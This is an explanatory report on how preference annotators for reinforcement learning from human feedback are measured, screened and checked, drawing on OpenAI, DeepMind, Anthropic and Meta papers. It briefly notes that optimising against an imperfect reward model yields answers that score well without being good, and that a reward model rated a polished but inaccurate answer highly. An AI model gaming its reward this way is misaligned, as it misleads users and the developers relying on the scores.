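# Calibrating human preference annotators for reinforcement learning from human feedback: what distinguishes strong annotators

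## What does a preference annotator do, and what would make one reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human judgements, scores highly. Preference annotators supply these judgements. They are paid to read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. In tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

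The method depends on annotators, who differ in how carefully they judge. One may check a doubtful claim before choosing, while another skims and picks whichever answer looks more thorough. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert writes that a developer may spend hundreds of thousands of dollars or more on these choices, and that collecting them is one of the most opaque parts of the process. Language models now supply some of the judgements that people used to give, though outsiders do not know what share.

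### From one choice to a trained model

A comparison, one item of the annotator's work, consists of a prompt, two answers and the choice between them. In an invented example, a user asks, "My recipe says 350 °F but my oven is in Celsius. What should I set it to?" Answer 1 says only "About 175 °C." Answer 2 gives the same figure, adds the conversion formula and suggests going 20 degrees lower in a fan oven.

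The annotator reads the prompt and both answers, then uses the developer's instructions to mark a preference on a scale. Lambert's example is a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers often keep only which answer won and discard how strongly the annotator preferred it. The InstructGPT contractors instead ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Their instructions were to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if that was very unclear.

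If the annotator picks answer 2, the record holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

The developer then uses many such records to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing its final layer and having it output a single number for each prompt and answer. Training raises the number for the chosen answer relative to that for the rejected one. After training on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the reward model could score answers that no annotator had read.

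In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because too much optimisation against an imperfect score produces answers that score well without being good. If annotators usually choose the fuller answer in cases like the oven question, the finished model will tend to write fuller answers about tax and gardening as well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still describes this sequence as standard. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to assess and motivate preference annotators, treats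 the two approaches together because both use the same kind of data.

### Why careful annotators sometimes differ

To turn choices into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The most common one, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and applies equally well to football teams and consumer products. It gives each answer a reward, r, and takes the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be the logistic function of the difference:

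P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

Under this formula, annotators will therefore sometimes disagree even if they all do the job properly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator's impression of each answer as its reward plus random noise, and the annotator picks the answer with the stronger impression. When answer 1's reward is higher by 1, two careful people who judge independently will both choose answer 1 about 53% of the time and both choose answer 2 about 7% of the time, so they agree on just over 60% of such comparisons.

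A close call is a comparison on which careful people split nearly evenly. The original oven question may be one, since some cooks want a number and others want the formula. Such cases are common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models built from preference data that people and language models curated together, reports that even trained annotators regularly struggled to say with confidence which of two answers was better.

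Training adjusts the reward model so that the score difference between two answers reproduces the observed split in choices. If 73 of 100 annotators choose answer 1, the best-fitting difference is 1. If a fifth of the choices instead come from people who toss a coin, the share for answer 1 drops to about 68% and the best-fitting difference shrinks to 0.78, though the better answer still scores higher. Such random carelessness blurs the scores, and more data can partly make up for it. A shared habit does more harm. If many annotators favour the longer answer without reading it, they push the scores towards longer answers, and collecting more of their choices only reinforces the error.

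The model also simplifies how people choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways real preferences violate it. People sometimes choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality stands out in each pair. Annotators also differ from one another in what they want. A split of 73 to 27 could mean that everyone wavers, or that 73 people always want the formula and 27 never do. One choice per person is not enough to tell which, but showing the same people the same comparison again would help. The split also doesn't show whether the 27 are mistaken or want something else, which is a question about values.

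### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a group of annotators is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It can also be used to compare one person's choices with a reference, such as an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. They compared this with an earlier project on summaries, in which the researchers themselves agreed with each other 73% of the time.

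Annotators will agree on some items by chance. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) shows that the rate of chance agreement depends on how many categories there are and how often each is used. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time if there are two equally common options, and a quarter of the time if there are four. If both choose at random but pick one of two options 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly below chance.

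Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved and divides it by the agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 72% of comparisons, and each chooses the first answer in half of them and the second in the other half, as one would expect if the software shuffles the order of the answers. Chance agreement is then 50%, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. Their agreement is a bit less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

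Kappa accounts for lopsided choices by estimating chance agreement from how often each annotator chooses each category. In an example from *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. One uses the first category 30 times and the other uses it 40 times, so chance agreement is 54% and kappa is about 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it is calculated from disagreements and can handle any number of annotators, missing answers and graded scales (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

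It is harder to say what counts as a good score. Carletta passed on a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences, that a kappa above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports tentative conclusions. By that standard, 0.44 is poor. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, flawless annotators would also agree about 72% of the time if every comparison had a difference in reward of about 1.6. A kappa of 0.44 can therefore come from careless annotators on easy comparisons or careful annotators on close ones, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, go further and caution that agreement may not mean much at all for preference tasks. Agreement is still useful for comparing annotators who judged the same comparisons, because they all faced the same difficulty.

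### Reliable, valid, and four kinds of strong

Harvey and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. An annotator's judgements are reliable if they are stable and reproducible, and valid if they assess what the developer wanted judged. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4 °C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. If the factory had printed its scale two degrees too high, it would still be more reliable, but every reading would be wrong.

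People can agree because they make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and so agree on a false account. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree because they have all misunderstood the concept or because the instructions misled them all in the same way.

"Strong annotator" can mean at least four things: careful, consistent, in agreement with a reference, or right. An annotator can easily have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose answer 2 in the oven comparison is still long and friendly but now recommends 200 °C (about 390 °F), which would scorch the cake. Suppose too that whoever wrote the answer key was in a hurry and marked answer 2 as better.

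Ana does the conversion carefully and correctly chooses answer 1, but her choice doesn't match the key. Ben always picks the longer answer without reading either. He would choose the same answer every time he saw this pair, and his choice matches the key, so he scores well on consistency and agreement with the key despite being neither careful nor right. Chloe reads both answers carefully but misremembers the formula and wrongly chooses answer 2. Dev tosses a coin and gets answer 1, so he is right by chance.

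Carefulness is the hardest of these qualities to observe because the finished record looks the same whether the annotator spent five minutes or five seconds on it, so developers have to infer it from other signs.

Researchers can check consistency more easily, by showing an annotator the same comparison twice, but few do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In their own test, sixteen people labelled 200 short texts across four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. These results show that a person's first answer may not be a settled opinion, but they are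 weak evidence of how consistent preference annotators usually are, because the texts came from a pool chosen for high disagreement and none of the tasks involved comparing answers.

The researchers also hoped that the two measures together would explain disagreement. People who disagreed with each other but stuck to their own labels would be expressing opinions, while those who also changed their own labels would be facing an unclear text. But when specialists sorted the texts by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories were not significantly related to the measurements. The specialists had trouble agreeing among themselves, so either the idea or the sorting could be at fault.

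The value of an annotator's agreement with a reference depends on the quality of the reference. Carletta argued that there are no real experts in subjective judgements, and that comparing novices with an "expert" mostly measures how well the written instructions convey what the expert thinks. This comparison is useful if the developer wants annotators to apply a particular policy, but it is weaker evidence that the annotators are right.

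The developer wants annotators to be right, but what counts as right is not always well defined. The altered oven question has a factually correct answer, so an annotator who rewards answer 2 for its confident tone has made an error that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names as typical. In the original pair, both answers give the correct temperature, and *How Humans Help LLMs* would class the choice between them with the many that have no "true label", because people may legitimately prefer different things. Even then, an annotator can misread what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors did not write most of the prompts and might misjudge what the user had meant. For example, an annotator who pictures a curious student will choose the answer with the formula, when the person who asked was in the middle of baking and wanted a number.

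### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two senses in this field. In the workplace sense, developers calibrate annotators by checking their work against a common standard and helping them get closer to it. A calibration task is a set of comparisons used for this. James describes calibrating annotators alongside training them, using structured feedback and worked examples. Lambert uses the word for the opening weeks of a data contract, which he says typically lasts six weeks. In those opening weeks, the buyer and supplier are still narrowing down what they want and can expect to throw away more of the data.

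An annotator is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if her stated confidence matches her accuracy, so that she is right on about 80% of the comparisons where she says she is 80% sure. The same idea applies to reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on graded preferences was better calibrated, and less confident on subtle comparisons, than one trained on choices alone.

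An annotator can choose accurately and still misjudge how certain to be. Suppose Ana gets 18 out of 20 comparisons right on a calibration task and marks all 20 "certain". She would pass most tests of her choices, but a developer who gave extra weight to choices marked "certain" would also give it to her two mistakes.

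## How have AI developers tested and chosen their annotators?

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published papers on models they had trained with human preferences. Some of these papers explain, often in an appendix, how the researchers chose their annotators. Their methods varied widely. DeepMind turned away three quarters of the candidates in its first round of testing, while Anthropic picked its annotators without testing their choices. The papers are now three to six years old and their models are long out of date, so they are best read as history.

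### Hiring people to judge as the researchers would

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project that trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers had reason to worry about their annotators because, in an earlier project of the same kind, annotators had liked summaries that copied sentences straight from the text. That project's model learned to write summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

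The new team therefore defined a good summary as one they would judge to be good. They hired annotators because they did not have time to make all the comparisons themselves. A strong annotator for this project was someone who made the choices the team would have made.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Qualities higher on the list count for more, but there are no fixed rules for weighing one against another, so annotators would have to learn this through practice and feedback.

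The larger group came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators started with paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who met minimum standards for speed and for rate of agreement with them, though the paper gives no figure for either. Slower annotators cost more per comparison because OpenAI paid by the hour.

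In ordinary work, annotators first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This revealed ambiguities that are hard to notice once you know the story. In one post from the paper, a man who once had a girlfriend for three years is preparing for his first ever date. His own summary starts "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader who hasn't seen the post could easily take to mean that he is dating again after a long relationship ended. After writing down their interpretations, annotators compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

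The researchers sent most comparisons to a single annotator, which gave them more data for their money but no second opinion. To keep some check on quality, they drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool used for calibration. This let them calculate how often annotators agreed, which they regarded as a crude measure of quality, and show annotators where they had differed from others.

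From time to time the researchers also did the task again themselves and measured how often each annotator agreed with them. They answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements over video. They kept good annotators for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

The researchers also checked for drift, a gradual change in the group's standards as new annotators join and experienced ones form habits. Most batches included some comparisons between a summary by the same baseline model and one by the person who had written the post. Because the sources of the summaries stayed the same, a change in how often annotators preferred the model's summaries would have shown that their standards had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, which makes a large shift in the group's preferences unlikely, but this check would not reveal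 one annotator becoming careless while another became stricter.

### How often annotators and researchers agreed

Stiennon and colleagues report that annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The 4-point gap is too small to show that the hired annotators had become better at the task than the researchers who designed it. The margins are one standard error each, so if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points.

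Both figures also cover only comparisons between two summaries by the same small model, because the researchers had judged more of these than of any other kind. They left out comparisons on which either person had no preference. For the data that trained the reward model, they estimate that annotators agreed with them 73% ± 3% of the time. The trained annotators therefore agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and in both cases people disagreed on roughly one comparison in four. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

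Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. This gap reflects the difficulty of the comparisons as well as the annotators' skill. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same fully trained model, while the easiest were between a weaker model's summary and the one supplied by the post's writer.

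The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Difficulty alone changed their agreement by 15 points, so it could also explain most of the 20-point range among annotators. That may be one reason why excluding the choices of annotators with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model.

### Screening for sensitive material

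By 2022 OpenAI needed annotators for a broader job. The InstructGPT contractors had to judge answers to requests that customers had actually sent to a language model, and some of those requests were hateful, sexual or political. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice a potentially harmful answer and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They screened a pool of candidates on four criteria:

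- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had marked the same material and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
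- **Writing answers.** Candidates wrote replies to a small set of delicate prompts that needed a nuanced response. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups between them, and the law did not allow them to hire by demographic criteria.

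Only the ranking exercise closely resembles the work of comparing answers. The writing exercise made sense because the same contractors also wrote example answers for the model to imitate.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The fourth criterion was a person's opinion of their own abilities, which had no right answer, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

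The researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If the screening comparisons had been as difficult as the ones they judged, a typical researcher would have struggled to reach the 75% bar on a test marked by a colleague.

The standard for annotators also changed during the project. The instructions for producing training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations the researchers asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Someone who kept correctly applying the first rule would have looked like a poor annotator under the second.

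### Did the screening work?

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators through the same companies, without a screening test. This group produced none of the training data, because the researchers wanted to know whether the model would also please annotators whose choices had not shaped it.

Annotators in the unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% ± 1.5% in the screened group. These margins are 95% confidence intervals, so the 4.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

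This result doesn't support the idea that screening makes a team more consistent, but it doesn't show that screening made the annotators worse either. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups may have judged different material. Annotators who rank several answers from similar models face more close choices, so even careful ones will disagree more often than annotators who compare InstructGPT with the much weaker GPT-3, where the better answer is often obvious.

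Three of the four screening criteria concerned sensitive material, and the fourth measured agreement with the researchers rather than with other annotators. A team chosen to cover many cultural groups might even disagree more, because its members would notice different problems. The unscreened group could also have agreed more often because its members shared a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. A fair test would give both groups the same comparisons and check their choices against an independent standard.

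Unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened annotators. When one model is much better than another, a developer may not need to screen annotators to find out which is better.

In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided their training annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices it had learned from. The small drop suggests the annotators on this team were largely interchangeable as a source of training data, though this may not hold for the candidates OpenAI rejected.

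### DeepMind's "super raters"

DeepMind set a higher standard for annotators on a narrower task. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that answers a question and backs up the answer with a quotation from a web page. Annotators saw two such answers and marked whether each was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the one they preferred and explained why in at least seven words.

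The researchers recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and accepted only people in the UK who had English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 people judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The 24 who passed had agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time on plausibility and support, and at least 85% of the time on which answer was better, leaving out ties. After three more rounds, the researchers had a pool of 113 "super raters", who supplied all the human judgements in the training data.

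With only 20 comparisons, luck affects who passes. If there were no ties, an annotator had to match the researchers on at least 17 to reach 85%. An annotator with a long-run agreement rate of 80% has about a 41% chance of reaching that score, and one with a rate of 90% has about a 13% chance of missing it. The additional requirement on plausibility and support made passing by luck less likely, but it also made good annotators more likely to fail.

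A low score did not necessarily mean that a candidate had been careless. Annotators had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that wasn't. In all other cases they could use their own judgement, though they were advised to favour answers that were helpful, fluent and quick to read. When both answers were plausible and supported, a candidate could follow the instructions exactly and still lose a mark for choosing differently from the researchers, so the test selected people who shared the researchers' taste as well as understanding the task.

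The researchers began each new task with a second, much easier check, in which annotators judged four examples where the better choice should have been obvious to anyone who understood the instructions. Annotators then saw the correct answers with an explanation, so the check also trained them. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% of people passed, compared with 24% in the first round of the main test, so most of the candidates DeepMind turned away could probably understand the task.

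For some of the final evaluations, the researchers brought in new annotators from outside the pool and relied on this easier check alone. Six of them judged each example, compared with three when super raters did the work, partly because the researchers expected to discard some of the data. Using outsiders had an advantage, because super raters had been chosen for agreeing with the researchers, and their approval of the finished model therefore partly reflected the researchers' own judgment.

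The project also illustrates that annotators can be reliable without measuring whether answers are true. Annotators judged the best model's answers to be plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations. But the model did no better than before on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The paper's explanation is that a document can support a false claim. Annotators were told to use no outside sources and, in the version of the task that quoted Wikipedia, to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. An annotator who followed these rules perfectly would approve a false answer if the quotation supported it.

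### Anthropic's bet on good writers

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its annotators held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

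The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies. They spot-checked the writing because they found it easier to assess than the choices between replies. They started with US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk who held its "master" qualification. About 20 of these workers had produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers assessed only those workers, on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They put the ones they liked on a list of "select" workers, who stayed for the rest of the research, and banned a few people whose work was very poor. They also hired some annotators through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

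Annotators mostly used their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a large, varied set of choices would be as good value for money as a smaller set they had checked intensively.

Anthropic's researchers did not select annotators for agreement with their own judgments, but they measured it afterwards. On about 320 comparisons, annotators agreed with them only about 63% of the time, which the researchers described as poor compared with OpenAI's results. They suspected that this sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the data as a whole. Letting annotators apply their own definitions probably lowered agreement too. The 63% figure doesn't show whether good writers make good judges, because there is no comparable figure for people whose writing failed the spot-check.

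The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained on the annotators' choices. A plausible reason is that random lapses partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, which would support the decision to prioritize quantity.

Habits that annotators share don't cancel out when their judgments are combined. The researchers had told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and annotators often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In one test, the reward model similarly scored a polished but inaccurate account of how US presidential elections work much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing. The researchers had written that example themselves, and the model may have misjudged it because it was unlike the text used in training. Still, annotators who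 don't check facts can't teach a reward model to penalise confident mistakes.

### Why the pass marks are hard to compare

The four projects measured agreement in different ways, as the table shows.

| Source | What researchers selected on | Pass mark | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Speed and agreement with researchers during paid training | Unpublished minimum | 73% with researchers across the training data |
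| Ouyang and colleagues | Flagging, ranking and writing tests, plus a self-assessment | About 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing | 72.6% with one another |
| *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* | Agreement with researchers on 20 comparisons | 85% | At least 85% with researchers on the entry test |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Quality of writing in conversations | None | About 63% with researchers |

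The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the teams, because it mixes agreement with a researcher, agreement with another annotator, and scores on entry tests. Entry test scores also overstate the ability of the people who passed, since some of them were lucky. Annotators judged different material too, from short summaries to open conversation.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that people agreed more often on which answer was better when the two answers were more distinct. Meta's annotators graded each preference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model for helpfulness predicted their choice 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time in the lowest category, which is close to guessing.

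The same annotator can therefore pass one test and fail another. Suppose she agrees with the researchers on 95% of clear comparisons and 60% of close calls. If four-fifths of a test's comparisons are clear, she will score 88% on average, which meets DeepMind's 85% pass mark. If half are clear, she will average about 78%, which meets OpenAI's 75% pass mark but not DeepMind's. If only one-fifth are clear, she will average 67% and fail both. It is hard to judge how demanding a developer was from its pass mark unless the developer also describes the questions.

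Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*, against roughly 65,000 in the dataset that OpenAI released from its summarization project. Drawing 10–20% of the questions from a shared pool, as OpenAI had done, would have required 140,000 to 280,000 judgements for checking alone. Meta also used the annotators' grades, training its reward model to put a wider gap between two answers when the annotator had marked a stronger preference. An annotator who chose the right answer but called every difference significant would have distorted the scores, and a test of choices alone could not have detected this.

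### What is known about current practice

Outsiders know much less about how developers choose annotators in 2026. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers trained annotators themselves and followed their work for the length of a project. The six-week supply contracts that Lambert describes leave less time for this. Under these contracts, the supplier may do much of the selecting, and the developer may know little about the annotators.

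## How well do test questions separate careful annotators from careless ones?

A developer that knows little about its annotators can still check their work as it comes in. It can have an expert judge a sample of the same comparisons and count how often the annotator and expert agree, or mix in gold questions, which are comparisons with answers settled in advance. Both checks work only if careful annotators match the expert or preset answers more often than careless ones. They usually do, but on much ordinary preference data the difference is only a few percentage points, too small for a short test to detect.

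### A model of carelessness

*How Humans Help LLMs* describes each annotator by a commitment level, η, which is the share of comparisons she judges carefully. She picks an answer at random on the rest, so an annotator with η = 0.8 guesses on one comparison in five. Even careful annotators differ on close calls, so the model includes a probability, p, for each comparison that a careful annotator will choose answer 1.

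Suppose an expert judges the same comparison independently and chooses answer 1 with probability q. If the annotator guesses, she matches the expert half the time. If she judges with care, they match when both choose answer 1 or both choose answer 2, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This equals (1 + c)/2, where

c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

The annotator is careful with probability η and guesses with probability 1 − η. Averaging over all the comparisons gives

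P(agreement) = η(1 + c̄)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is the average of c.

c̄ is high when the comparisons are clear and the annotator and the expert tend to prefer the same answers. If each would choose answer 1 with 90% probability, c is 0.64 and a careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If each would choose it with 60% probability, c is only 0.04 and they agree 52% of the time, two percentage points more than if she guessed at random. If she would choose answer 1 with 90% probability and the expert would choose answer 2 with 90% probability, c is negative and they agree 18% of the time, so she would score better by guessing.

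The formula contains only the product of c̄ and η, so a developer can work out η from an agreement rate only if it already knows c̄. An annotator who guesses on one comparison in five agrees with the expert 66% of the time if c̄ = 0.4. An annotator who never guesses but whose taste is a little further from the expert's, giving c̄ = 0.32, has the same agreement rate.

### How long a test has to be

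Suppose a developer wants to distinguish annotators who are always careful from those who guess on one comparison in five. The test should give someone who guesses that often at most a 5% chance of passing, and a careful annotator at least an 80% chance.

If c̄ is 0.4, careful annotators agree with the expert 70% of the time and careless ones 66%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, the developer needs about 850 questions to tell the two groups apart, with a pass mark just under 69%. If c̄ is 0.9, the agreement rates are 95% and 86%, and about 70 questions are enough. With 73 questions, the developer could allow up to five mismatches.

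Clearer questions widen the gap between careful and careless annotators from 4 points to 9, which by itself cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of about five. They also reduce the effect of luck, because the score of someone who agrees with the reference 95% of the time varies less from test to test than the score of someone who agrees 70% of the time. If careful annotators matched the reference on every question, 29 questions would be enough. The developer could fail anyone who made a mistake, and a person who guesses on one question in five has only about a 5% chance of making none.

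Few people are careful all the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives the example of a developer that aims for 95% commitment and penalizes annotators at 80% or below. Distinguishing 95% commitment from 80% with the same error rates takes about 1,500 questions when c̄ is 0.4 and about 140 when it is 0.9.

Even a test of the right length can reject many careful annotators. If 80 of 100 annotators are always careful and 20 guess on one comparison in five, the developer's test will on average fail 19 of the 20 but also 16 of the 80. Nearly half of the people it rejects will be careful annotators.

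Shorter tests can still catch people who guess a lot. One of the entry tests for *Llama 2* had 31 questions, in which candidates graded answers or ranked several answers to the same prompt. Meta passed candidates who agreed with its own team's responses on more than 26 questions. If c̄ on such a test were 0.9, a candidate who was always careful would pass about 98% of the time, and one who guessed on half the questions would pass about 5% of the time. But one who guessed on a fifth of them would pass about 56% of the time. If c̄ were only 0.4, the same pass mark would reject about 98% of even the careful candidates.

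### Why close calls make checking expensive

A cleverer test than counting agreements might need fewer questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* therefore works out a limit that no method of checking annotators' choices against the comparisons can beat, even if the developer knows exactly how careful people would split on every one. The limit applies to the combined error, which is the chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one:

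combined error ≥ ½ e^(−nD)

Here n is the number of comparisons the developer inspects, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two annotators' choice probabilities differ on a typical comparison. When careful people split nearly evenly, a careful annotator's choices look much like random guesses, so D is tiny. The table applies the formula to an annotator who is always careful and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons.

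| How careful people split | Careful annotator picks the popular answer | Annotator who guesses on a fifth picks it | Fewest comparisons for a combined error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 58% | About 1,940 |
| 75–25 | 75% | 70% | About 250 |
| 95–5 | 95% | 86% | About 28 |

The researchers calculated the limit for four real preference datasets. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a developer would have to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons per annotator to reduce the combined error to a reasonable level. For Skywork's dataset, a curated selection of public preference data, the developer would need far fewer because the better answer was mostly clear.

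HelpSteer gives an example of a difficult comparison. Both answers to the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" are long paragraphs that go from simple platforms through medieval canopy beds to the variety of beds available today. The researchers thought it unclear which was better. An expert who saw which answer an annotator chose would learn almost nothing about whether the annotator had read them.

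These figures are rough because the researchers had to estimate how people would split. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they used reward models corrected for overconfidence. For HelpSteer, they used the average of people's scores on five qualities. For UltraFeedback, they used GPT-4's scores, so that result reflects how close together a language model rated the answers. Skywork's comparisons may also look clearer than they are, since the reward model came from the same project as the dataset and may have been trained on those comparisons. The broad pattern is still believable because it follows mathematically from the comparisons being close.

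The researchers imagine an annotator who makes 1,000 choices a week. To check her work every week, an expert would have to repeat a few hundred of them. A company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the annotation, but would then need a way to check the experts. The researchers instead propose showing annotators some comparisons twice, which requires no expert. Gold questions also avoid this weekly expert review, because the developer can choose clear ones and reuse the answers for everyone.

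### How to choose gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for a gold question. Its answer should be highly certain, since a wrong answer to an ambiguous question is weak evidence of carelessness. It should also have the same format as ordinary questions, or annotators could recognize it and make an effort only when tested.

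Finding such questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers used a reward model. For each comparison, the model's scores give an estimated probability, p̂, that people would prefer answer 1. The researchers then calculated

certainty = 2 × |p̂ − ½|

which is 0 when the model has no preference and close to 1 when it strongly favours one answer. They ranked the comparisons by certainty and took the ones at the top. Human experts can then remove any that look doubtful.

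To check that high certainty goes with a clear answer, the researchers compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. On most datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the preferences among the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. Its accuracy was lower when they included less certain comparisons. Two other reward models showed similar trends. Some of this agreement was easier to achieve than it sounds, because the researchers kept only comparisons between a safe and an unsafe answer from one dataset, and the preferences in another came from GPT-4.

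A 90% accurate answer key is also not good enough. If one gold question in ten has the wrong answer, an annotator who gets everything right will score 90%, which is what someone who guesses on a fifth of the questions would average against a perfect key. The experts' review is therefore important, unless the developer keeps only a much smaller set of questions with more certain answers.

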